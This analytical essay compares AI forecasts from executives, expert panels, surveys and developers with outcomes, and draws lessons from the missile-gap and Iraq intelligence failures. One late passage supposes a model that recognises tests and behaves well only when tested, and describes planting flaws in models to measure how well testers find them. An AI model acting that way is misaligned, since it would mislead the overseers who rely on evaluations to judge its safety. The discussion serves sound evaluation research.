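Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we may see" AI agents join the workforce in 2025. The Ledger also marks this claim as missed, but a scorer who followed Mandel and Barnes would leave it out of the main analysis. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the next year. "Probable" has a midpoint of 67.5% on the American yardstick, which gives a penalty of 0.46.

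The Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026, and only one had come true. This is a poor guide to how often leaders are right, because the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold. It also records hits and misses without probabilities, and uses AI models, including xAI's Grok, to check at least some of its verdicts. Comparing leaders with other forecasters would require everyone to answer the same questions.

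A company can also set its own goal and then judge whether it has met it. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and added that "we may totally fail at this goal". In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had succeeded by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

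Altman's announcement gave a date but no probability or test for success. Help Net Security reported in September that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. This does not disprove OpenAI's claim, because the definition allows for human direction. But an outside judge might have set a limit on such help beforehand, and the verdict could have depended on that limit. Counting the goal as met is reasonable, but it deserves much less weight than a forecast judged by someone else. OpenAI also had control over the outcome it was predicting.

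### GPT-2 and the charges of bias

Critics of developers' warnings often cite GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, as a false alarm. The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse" so far. GPT-2 was weak by the standards of later models.

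OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 was a precaution that included no date or probability, and the company presented the staged release as an experiment. Nine months without obvious misuse of the smaller versions is some evidence that the danger was modest, but it can't show what an immediate full release would have done. The broader concern looks better founded now than in 2019, since people have used stronger models for all three purposes OpenAI warned about. But there is little sign that releasing GPT-2, the model OpenAI initially withheld, did much harm.

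Critics still say that AI developers gain from alarm about AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened people to get rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Warnings can also work as advertising, because a model that is dangerous to banks sounds powerful enough to be worth paying for.

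Developers can reply that some of their warnings cost them money, and that a company seeking only publicity could have got it for less money. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and accepted that its safety checks would sometimes block legitimate work. This reply is fairly strong for the warnings about Astra but much weaker for warnings given in interviews, which involve no such losses.

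The opposite charge is that developers gain by making their models seem safe. They want to release their models, they write the thresholds, and they decide whether a model has crossed them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that several measure their risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review the August report, though the company's own model is not an independent reviewer. According to the Russian article, the model's review described the report as mostly candid but one section as more reassuring than the full record justified. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

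Anthropic's best answer to this charge is that it raised its own risk rating and disclosed that its filters had failed. Neither helped sell the product. However, the disclosure came months after the February report had reassured readers without accounting for the problem.

The two charges are compatible, because a developer may profit both from overstating what its model can do and from understating the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI made claims about both on 1 September, when it announced that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The record so far leans slightly towards this pattern. Amodei, Altman and Musk all expected too much too soon, while Anthropic later judged that its rating of the remaining risk had been too low. These are only a handful of cases, and the Ledger chose some of them for their boldness.

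A longer series of ratings would provide a better test. If a company's estimates are honest and use all its evidence, nobody should be able to predict whether its revisions will raise or lower the estimate on average. For a rare risk, that means many small reductions during uneventful months and an occasional sharp rise. A single rise from "very low" to "low" fits that pattern. If the next several revisions are also increases, with no reductions between them and no change in the models to explain them, the earlier ratings were probably too low.

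## How expert panels and surveys did on AI forecasts

The eight British judgements had a mean Brier score of 0.10, but it is hard to say how good that is without knowing how other forecasters would have done on the same questions. Independent panels can supply such comparisons. Most of their members have no commercial or political stake in the answers, and the organisers collect numerical probabilities for events they have defined beforehand. The panels described here answered different questions from the British ones, so their results can't show whether 0.10 was a good score. They show how hard AI is to forecast and in which direction careful outsiders tend to be wrong.

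That direction depends on the type of question. *Capability* questions are about what AI models will be able to do, *adoption* questions are about how much people will use and pay for them, and *harm* questions are about the damage that follows. Most of the settled questions are about capability.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were *superforecasters*, people chosen for a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025.

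Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI systems reached:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
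| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, the mean Brier penalty is 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Forecasting 50% every time would give a penalty of 0.25.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

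The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so always trusting one group would have meant relying on the less accurate forecasts in one of them.

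Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and these rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

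The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would indicate whose long-range estimates of catastrophe to trust. But the correlations between the two were all close to zero and not statistically significant, so neither people who are very worried about AI nor people who are not can claim that the best forecasters share their view. The accuracy scores were based on 38 questions, many of them easy, which makes them a noisy measure of skill, and this noise would make a real correlation look weaker. The next questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

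### Other tests of capability forecasts

Machine-learning researchers did better in an earlier survey. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked them when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the results, pointed out that many of the forecasts were for the next decade and would test the experts' reliability.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. The experts had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.19, and it would have worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 if they had made every date 1.5 times as distant or 1.5 times as close. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* examined the same milestones and also concluded that the experts got the overall pace "just right".

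The score of 0.19 is only slightly better than the 0.215 that someone would have scored by giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that actually happened. But the experts did not know that share in advance, and Levermore's rounding of their probabilities probably made their score a little worse. They also had some idea of the order in which the milestones would arrive, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones at random. AI progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

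The wording of the questions made a large difference to the forecasts. When the survey's organisers asked in which year AI would have a 50% chance of being able to write a top-forty song, the median answer was ten years away. When they asked for the probability that it could do so within ten years, the median was 27.5%. If AI could write one within ten years, the first answer would receive a penalty of 0.25 and the second 0.53.

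Superforecasters also underestimated progress on AI tests in a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated it by the widest margin, while Steinhardt himself and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

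Metaculus has also scored its own record on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. Its users' combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207 (lower is better), and a version that gave more weight to users with good records scored 0.182. A critic had called the site's AI forecasts "near chance" based on a score of 0.237 on a smaller set of questions. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on questions whose true probability lies between 30% and 70%. In its simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd did worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a good answer to the claim that the forecasts were near chance, but it doesn't establish that the crowd was well calibrated.

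Forecasters did best in a survey about 2025 that the website AI Digest ran. AI Digest, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, and the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, reviewed the answers of 421 people.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
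| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low for Cybench and OSWorld, and too high for SWE-Bench Verified. Respondents who answered later had more information, because the organisers added results from OpenAI's o3 model several weeks after the survey opened. These raised several of the starting scores, including FrontierMath's from 2% to 24%. The respondents were also unusual, in that AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Within the group, though, the forecasts of people who expected this later were about as accurate as those of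 people who expected it sooner.

Experts' forecasts missed by more in the Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, a panel known as LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, alongside superforecasters and the public. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

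A reader pointed out in a comment on that post that the test set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. If these were a random sample of hard problems, the 95% interval for the model's true success rate would be about 12% to 62%. The forecast was still wrong, because the question resolves on the best score rather than underlying ability, but the panel may have misjudged the technology by less than it misjudged the score.

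LEAP also had a problem with wording. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics found an error involving a question framed as a prediction of other people's judgements. Such a question can be useful when no event would settle the matter, but the probability that experts will agree about something differs from the probability that it will happen.

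### Few questions, and most of them linked

Forecasters have had fewer separate surprises about AI than the lists suggest. Both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament included the MATH test, and general improvements in language models raised scores on nearly every test. Epoch notes that results on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate quite closely with those on the other three tests in its survey.

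The four results in the 2022 tournament favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1 if the results are treated as independent and each group's probabilities are multiplied together. If all four had a single cause, they would count as one piece of evidence, favouring the experts by between two and four to one.

More generally, suppose the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r with one another. Their mean is then only as informative as the mean of

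n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent errors. If r were 0.7, the five tests in Epoch's review would be worth 1.3 independent ones. Even if r were only 0.1, Metaculus's 64 questions would be worth about nine. Metaculus's simulation assumed that the questions were independent, so luck could have moved its score further than the simulation showed.

The repeated errors over several years are stronger evidence than the number of tests. Superforecasters in Steinhardt's contest underestimated AI progress in the first year, and after seeing those results they underestimated it again in the second.

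### Adoption

Forecasts of adoption have missed in both directions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 settled questions from a set of 111 that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned. The forecasts were too low for AI tests and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too high for economic indicators, though that gap could be due to chance. Across all the questions there was no overall bias, because the errors cancelled out, much as they did in the British documents.

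Prieto doubts that some of these indicators are very informative about AI. The supercomputers in one set of questions mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a given half-year depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also settled before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

In the survey about 2025, forecasters made the opposite mistake about revenue and guessed too low. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion that respondents saw. Epoch puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that, as the more optimistic respondents might have done, still gives only $19.2 billion.

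The same people overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Public opinion had hardly moved during a year in which revenue grew almost fivefold.

### Todd's review and the *AI 2027* scenario

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed forecasts covering the previous 18 months. It concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, also graded five of his own forecasts. Three results fell within his ranges, and in the other two cases progress was much faster than he had expected. The review is an informal blog post without a fixed sample of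 questions or a common scoring rule.

His figure of 40% for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 is close to Epoch's 40.7%, and his verdict on superforecasters agrees with the results of the 2022 tournament and Steinhardt's contest. But he gives 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute gives 33% for GPT-5.2. On a 15-problem set, these scores would be eight and five problems solved, so the figures may come from different models or problem sets. Both are well above the panel's forecast.

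Todd also says that most forecasters expected METR's time horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows that LEAP's panellists forecast METR's time horizons in their eighth survey, which ran in April and May 2026. If Todd's figure comes from that survey, the panellists were predicting something that had just happened or was about to, and they were wrong partly because they had not kept up with the news.

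Todd's most striking example is from mathematics. He reports that in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem, each of which carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet validated the proof. LEAP's experts had been much less sceptical than the researchers, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

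"Almost everyone" is an overstatement, because the median respondent to the AI Digest survey was right about FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified. Todd is also rather generous to company leaders. He says readers would have done pretty well to assume that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months, which allows for a delay of up to twice the stated period. Company leaders look worse in AI Forecast Ledger's tally of bold predictions, though one of its four misses was not a company leader's.

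Todd counts *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, among the most accurate forecasts. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and then improving very quickly. He cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed a year after publication would happen 13 to 17 months after publication. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

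That is a good result for a scenario that many readers thought extreme, but its writers graded it themselves. They described the course of events they thought most likely but gave no probability for each step, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. The grade also covers only the pace of progress so far, and most of the danger in the scenario comes later.

### Forecasts of harm

None of the scored results above measures deaths, injuries or money lost because of AI. The closest are three questions in the AI Digest survey about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. The median respondent put the chance of a rise at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (from medium to high). All three rises happened, giving a mean Brier score of 0.26. If the three were independent and the forecasts exactly right,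 all of them would happen about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the forecasters underestimated the risks. A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

Epoch concludes that respondents underestimated how much AI could help non-experts with biological and similar weapons, and thinks GPT-5.2 seems to have met the standard for "high". But OpenAI first applied that rating as a precaution, and the randomised trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit to novices. Someone who correctly predicted that those models would help novices little could still have scored badly on this question by not predicting OpenAI's caution. Even a correct finding that a model has a dangerous ability would not show that anyone had been harmed.

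The 2022 tournament included questions about bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The organisers' summary gives no separate scores for them and says only that many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who gives 5% to such an event scores 0.0025 when it doesn't happen, while the no-change rule scores 0, the best possible score. This small difference does not show that 5% was too high. The rule will keep scoring better until the first disaster, when it will score 1, the worst possible score.

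Job losses are the one possible harm with a visible outcome so far. Todd says that most forecasters, including him, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and that none have appeared. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and finds the lack of economic disruption more puzzling as a result. A few respondents to the AI Digest survey wrongly expected job market disruption to push public concern above 5% in 2025.

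Forecasters who underestimate AI's abilities can still be right about its effects, or even overestimate them, because they can also misjudge how many people will misuse the models. If models turn out twice as capable as expected but only half as many people misuse them, the two errors may roughly cancel out. The British government's 2023 paper forecast more political harm than researchers later found, even though AI was improving quickly.

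In 2030 there will be more evidence of how well the tournament's forecasters predicted harm in general. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by then, and they forecast whether nuclear weapons would cause significant casualties. Both questions count events whether or not AI played a part.

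## Two overstated threat estimates: the missile gap and Iraqi weapons

Most forecasts of harm from AI have no outcomes yet, but some older official threat estimates do. In February 1960 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on launchers by the middle of 1961, but it had only four by then. In October 2002 the agencies concluded that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators who searched the country after the American invasion found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Both estimates were secret at first, but enough of each is now public to see where the reasoning failed.

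### The missile estimates from 1957 to 1961

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In November, American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan's account in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. In December they brought the date forward to between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Howard Stoertz reviewed the estimates for the CIA in 1968. He wrote in the agency's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) that they "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects and that the December estimate was the least accurate.

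These early figures described what the Soviet Union *could* have, so a scorer who followed Mandel and Barnes would leave them out of the main analysis. From 1960 the agencies projected what they thought it *would* have. Three of the projections below come from declassified estimates: the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960), *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (August 1960) and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961). The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the rest come from Bird and Bird's collection.

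| Date of estimate | Mid-1961: CIA or majority | Mid-1961: Army and Navy | Mid-1961: Air Force | Mid-1963: CIA or majority | Mid-1963: Army and Navy | Mid-1963: Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | 185 | 350–450 | no separate figure | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 |
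| September 1961 | 10–25 | no dissent | about 50 | 75–125 | no dissent | about 250 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | | | 91 | | |

The February 1960 projection for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The Army and Navy came closer, but their August figure of 50 was still more than twelve times too high. They lowered it to "a few" only in June 1961, when the projected date had arrived.

Popular accounts often misstate the final correction. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) repeats a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, that the 1961 estimate counted "exactly four ICBMs". The declassified text gives 10 to 25 launchers. Analysts established the figure of four later, after studying the whole Soviet programme of the 1960s.

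In February 1960 all the agencies agreed that the Soviet Union was "unlikely" to have more than 200 launchers in mid-1961. Their conclusions gave no probability for fewer than 140, and the actual number was in that range. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, explained a year later that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They felt they had no choice, because no other threat to the country was as serious. But they could have given a wider range. A range that started near zero would have reflected the evidence much better, though it would have been little help in planning a defence budget.

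### Where the hundreds of missiles came from

The figure of 500 seems to predate the missiles. In July 1955, American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bison long-range bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, estimated the factory's output from its floor space, and added the output of a second factory they expected the Soviets to build. They projected roughly 500 bombers by the early 1960s. This was also about the number the Soviet Union would need to destroy its presumed targets, according to American targeting studies.

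CIA economists then examined photographs of the bombers' tail numbers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, and concluded that the factory made planes in batches of five instead of the assumed ten. The bomber forecast collapsed in 1957, just as the ICBM tests began. Kaplan argues that Air Force analysts essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. Stoertz's review gives more defensible reasons for the high missile estimates, including the success of Soviet shorter-range missiles and the apparent decision to cut bombers in favour of rockets. Both accounts may be right, since Stoertz's reasons could explain why analysts expected a large force but not why they arrived at 500 again.

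The analysts noticed when one of their short-term forecasts failed. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests by the following July, but there had been only 15 by late August. The panel dropped the idea of a crash programme, but still thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962.

In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senators suspected a trick to make the gap disappear. Intentions were the better thing to estimate, but nobody could observe them directly, so analysts relied partly on calculating how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy the American bomber bases. By August they conceded that the results varied too much with the assumptions to be a reliable basis for an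 estimate. American experience was also a poor guide because, as the CIA explained in an annex (June 1961), both countries were new to large missiles and would not necessarily operate them in the same way.

The first Soviet ICBM worked well as a rocket, but it was a poor weapon because its fuel could not stay in the missile for long and it needed enormous support facilities. Analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

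Satellite photographs settled the matter. The first successful camera satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. With this evidence, the agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and there were 91. Largely the same people had been wrong by a factor of dozens eighteen months earlier, which suggests that they had lacked evidence more than skill. Assumptions mattered too, since British analysts with very similar raw intelligence overestimated the ICBM programme by less.

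### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

United Nations weapons inspectors left Iraq at the end of 1998. According to FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute, analysts then had to base their estimates of Iraq's weapons mostly on assumptions about what its leader, Saddam Hussein, wanted. US intelligence agencies delivered their National Intelligence Estimate to Congress on 1 October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on war.

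| Judgement | Evidence | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq held 100–500 tons of chemical agent and was making more | No new information for the upper figure, which came from the stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War | No stockpile; Iraq had destroyed it in 1991 |
| Iraq had biological weapons and could make them in mobile plants | For Iraq's ability to make them, a defector with questionable motives and a journal article | No weapons and no mobile plants |
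| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a weapon before 2010 | Purchases of aluminium tubes and machinery | No active programme since 1991; the tubes were for ordinary rockets |

The agencies expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and "moderate confidence" that it was likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. Confidence is not the same as likelihood, but most readers in 2002 surely took "high confidence" to mean near certainty. If it meant a 95% probability, the Brier penalty for a false judgement is 0.90. The three judgements were not separate tests, because all depended on the belief that Saddam was hiding weapons.

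Some officials dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably not for enriching uranium.

Three official inquiries examined the failure. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the main judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. The same month, Lord Butler's review in Britain criticised a claim that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes. It found that the Joint Intelligence Committee should not have published the claim without explaining which weapons it thought the claim referred to. In March 2005 the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that American intelligence agencies had been wrong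 about almost everything they said about Iraq's weapons before the war.

In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2006) criticizes the inquiries nearly as harshly as the agencies. He accuses the investigators of political bias and excessive hindsight, and says that neither they nor the analysts followed good social-science practice, such as comparing cases and testing alternative explanations.

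### Capacity and intention

In 1960 the agencies agreed, probably correctly, that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity for a force of several hundred missiles, but they wrongly assumed that the Soviets had decided to use that capacity. Analysts assessing Iraq made the opposite inference, taking Saddam's presumed wish for weapons as evidence that he had them.

The first mistake is easy to repeat with AI. A reader who treats a "Critical" rating as a forecast of attacks has not considered who will carry them out. The British government may have made the same mistake in its overstated forecast of political harm.

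But capacity is more likely to lead to use with AI than it was with missiles. One government's decision made the missile forecast wrong, whereas millions of people may have access to an AI model and only one of them has to misuse it. If ten million people use a model and each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting some harm with it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. Official estimates need to forecast the occurrence of misuse separately from the damage it does, because capability is good evidence that some misuse will occur but a poor guide to how much damage will follow.

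### Old figures in new estimates

Analysts recycled a number in the Iraq estimate too, taking its upper limit of 500 tons from before 1991, as with the earlier figure of 500 bombers. The Senate committee described the fault more generally, saying that analysts built new judgements on earlier ones without carrying forward the doubts about them.

AI developers risk the same error of carrying old assumptions forward when they rate a new model by comparing it with the last one, as Anthropic did with Opus 5. But evidence about AI arrives much faster. The missile analysts had to wait about three years for good photographs, while the UK's AI Security Institute needed only three months to revise its estimate of how fast AI's hacking ability was growing. The institute's old estimate understated the danger, so old assumptions can make estimates too low as well as too high.

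### When investigators find nothing

By April 1960 an inter-agency group had examined about 95 possible ICBM launch areas. It confirmed one, the known test range. It rated four others as possible, twelve as undetermined and none as probable, and it doubted or dismissed the rest. CIA analysts had also calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they saw no trace of such an effort. Stoertz records that the estimators still decided they could not take the lack of firm evidence of deployment to mean that there was no deployment. In the August 1960 estimate the Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that much of the evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient "leads to unrealistic over-estimation".

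How much weight did the negative evidence deserve? That depends on how thoroughly the agencies had searched. If a country has n sites scattered at random and the search covers a fraction c of the ground, the chance of missing every site is

(1 − c)ⁿ

At the eight launchers per site that analysts assumed in 1961, a force of 150 launchers would need about 19 sites. A search covering a tenth of the likely regions would miss all 19 about 13.5% of the time, so finding nothing would cut the odds of a large force by a factor of about seven. If the search covered half, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 500,000. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the likely regions, and they had found only five confirmed or possible sites.

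Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported no signs of revived weapons programmes. FPRI finds that this had no apparent effect on the agencies' analysis, because they had already attributed the gaps in their information to Iraqi concealment. Their view was therefore consistent with inspectors either finding weapons or finding none. Jervis gives another example from Iran in 1978. American analysts believed that the Shah would crack down if the unrest were serious, so they took his failure to do so as a sign that he was in control, but he fell within months.

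This problem is acute for people who test AI models, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Testers who treat good behaviour as a sign of deception repeat the mistake made about Iraqi weapons, but treating it as proof of safety is the opposite mistake. Unlike the missile analysts, AI developers can measure how good their search is, by deliberately training a flaw into a model and seeing how often testers find it.

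Suppose testers find such flaws 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, and that a developer starts with a 20% belief that a new model has one. A clean result should lower that belief to about 5%. The belief should fall less if natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones, which seems quite likely.

### Dissent and secrecy

The August 1960 estimate included 36 dissenting footnotes. Readers could see that the agencies' forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700 launchers, which was far more informative than the CIA's figure of 400 alone. Little of this disagreement appeared in public debate. Similarly, the unclassified version of the 2002 Iraq estimate, which the CIA released three days after the original, played down the agencies' divisions and removed phrases such as "we judge".

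Dissenters sometimes have a stake in the estimate. The Air Force gave the highest figures for Soviet missiles, and a large Soviet force would have justified a large American one under Air Force control. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest. Thomas Lanphier, who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests, also had an interest, because he worked for the company that made America's Atlas missile. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth, but anyone who simply trusted their lower figures would have been relying on their budget interests as much as on their analysis.

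Appointing someone to disagree is also less useful than it sounds. Jervis notes that Israeli intelligence had a team that argued the opposite case on Iraq but persuaded nobody. Showing the disagreements that already exist among analysts would improve official AI estimates more. The British cyber centre gives one probability term for each judgement, so outsiders cannot tell whether its analysts all agreed on "unlikely" or split between "remote chance" and "likely".

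Secrecy prevented checks inside the government as well as outside. The Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites that it did not share with the inter-agency committee on missiles until the committee formally demanded it. When analysts from several agencies reviewed the sites together, they ruled out most of them.

Outsiders can check far more about AI than they could about Soviet missiles or Iraqi weapons. Anyone can question a released model, rerun a published test or repeat the randomised trial of novices in a laboratory, whereas nobody outside a few governments could photograph Kazakhstan from space in 1960. But several of the most important facts about AI are still secret, including what unreleased models can do, what attackers typed and what malware states hold.

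AI developers assess their own products and may gain from either alarm or reassurance, a conflict of interest with no exact counterpart in the missile gap or the Iraqi weapons case. They also know their products far better than the Air Force knew the Soviet missile force. The remedy of 1960 still applies, which is to require whoever holds the evidence to show it to people with different interests.

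### Bad analysis or threat inflation

Jervis blames the Iraq failure mainly on ordinary errors of reasoning. Analysts favoured evidence that fitted their existing beliefs and ignored evidence that did not. By contrast, Kaufmann (2004) writes in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* that the exaggerations "did not result from mistakes by U.S. intelligence agencies". In his account, senior officials chose their policy first and then picked the assessments that would help to sell it.

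Kaufmann defines *threat inflation* by four signs, any of which is enough: claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible; worst-case claims on many largely unrelated questions; a lower standard of proof for alarming evidence than for reassuring evidence; and circular arguments. As an example of a circular argument, he says officials used Saddam's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

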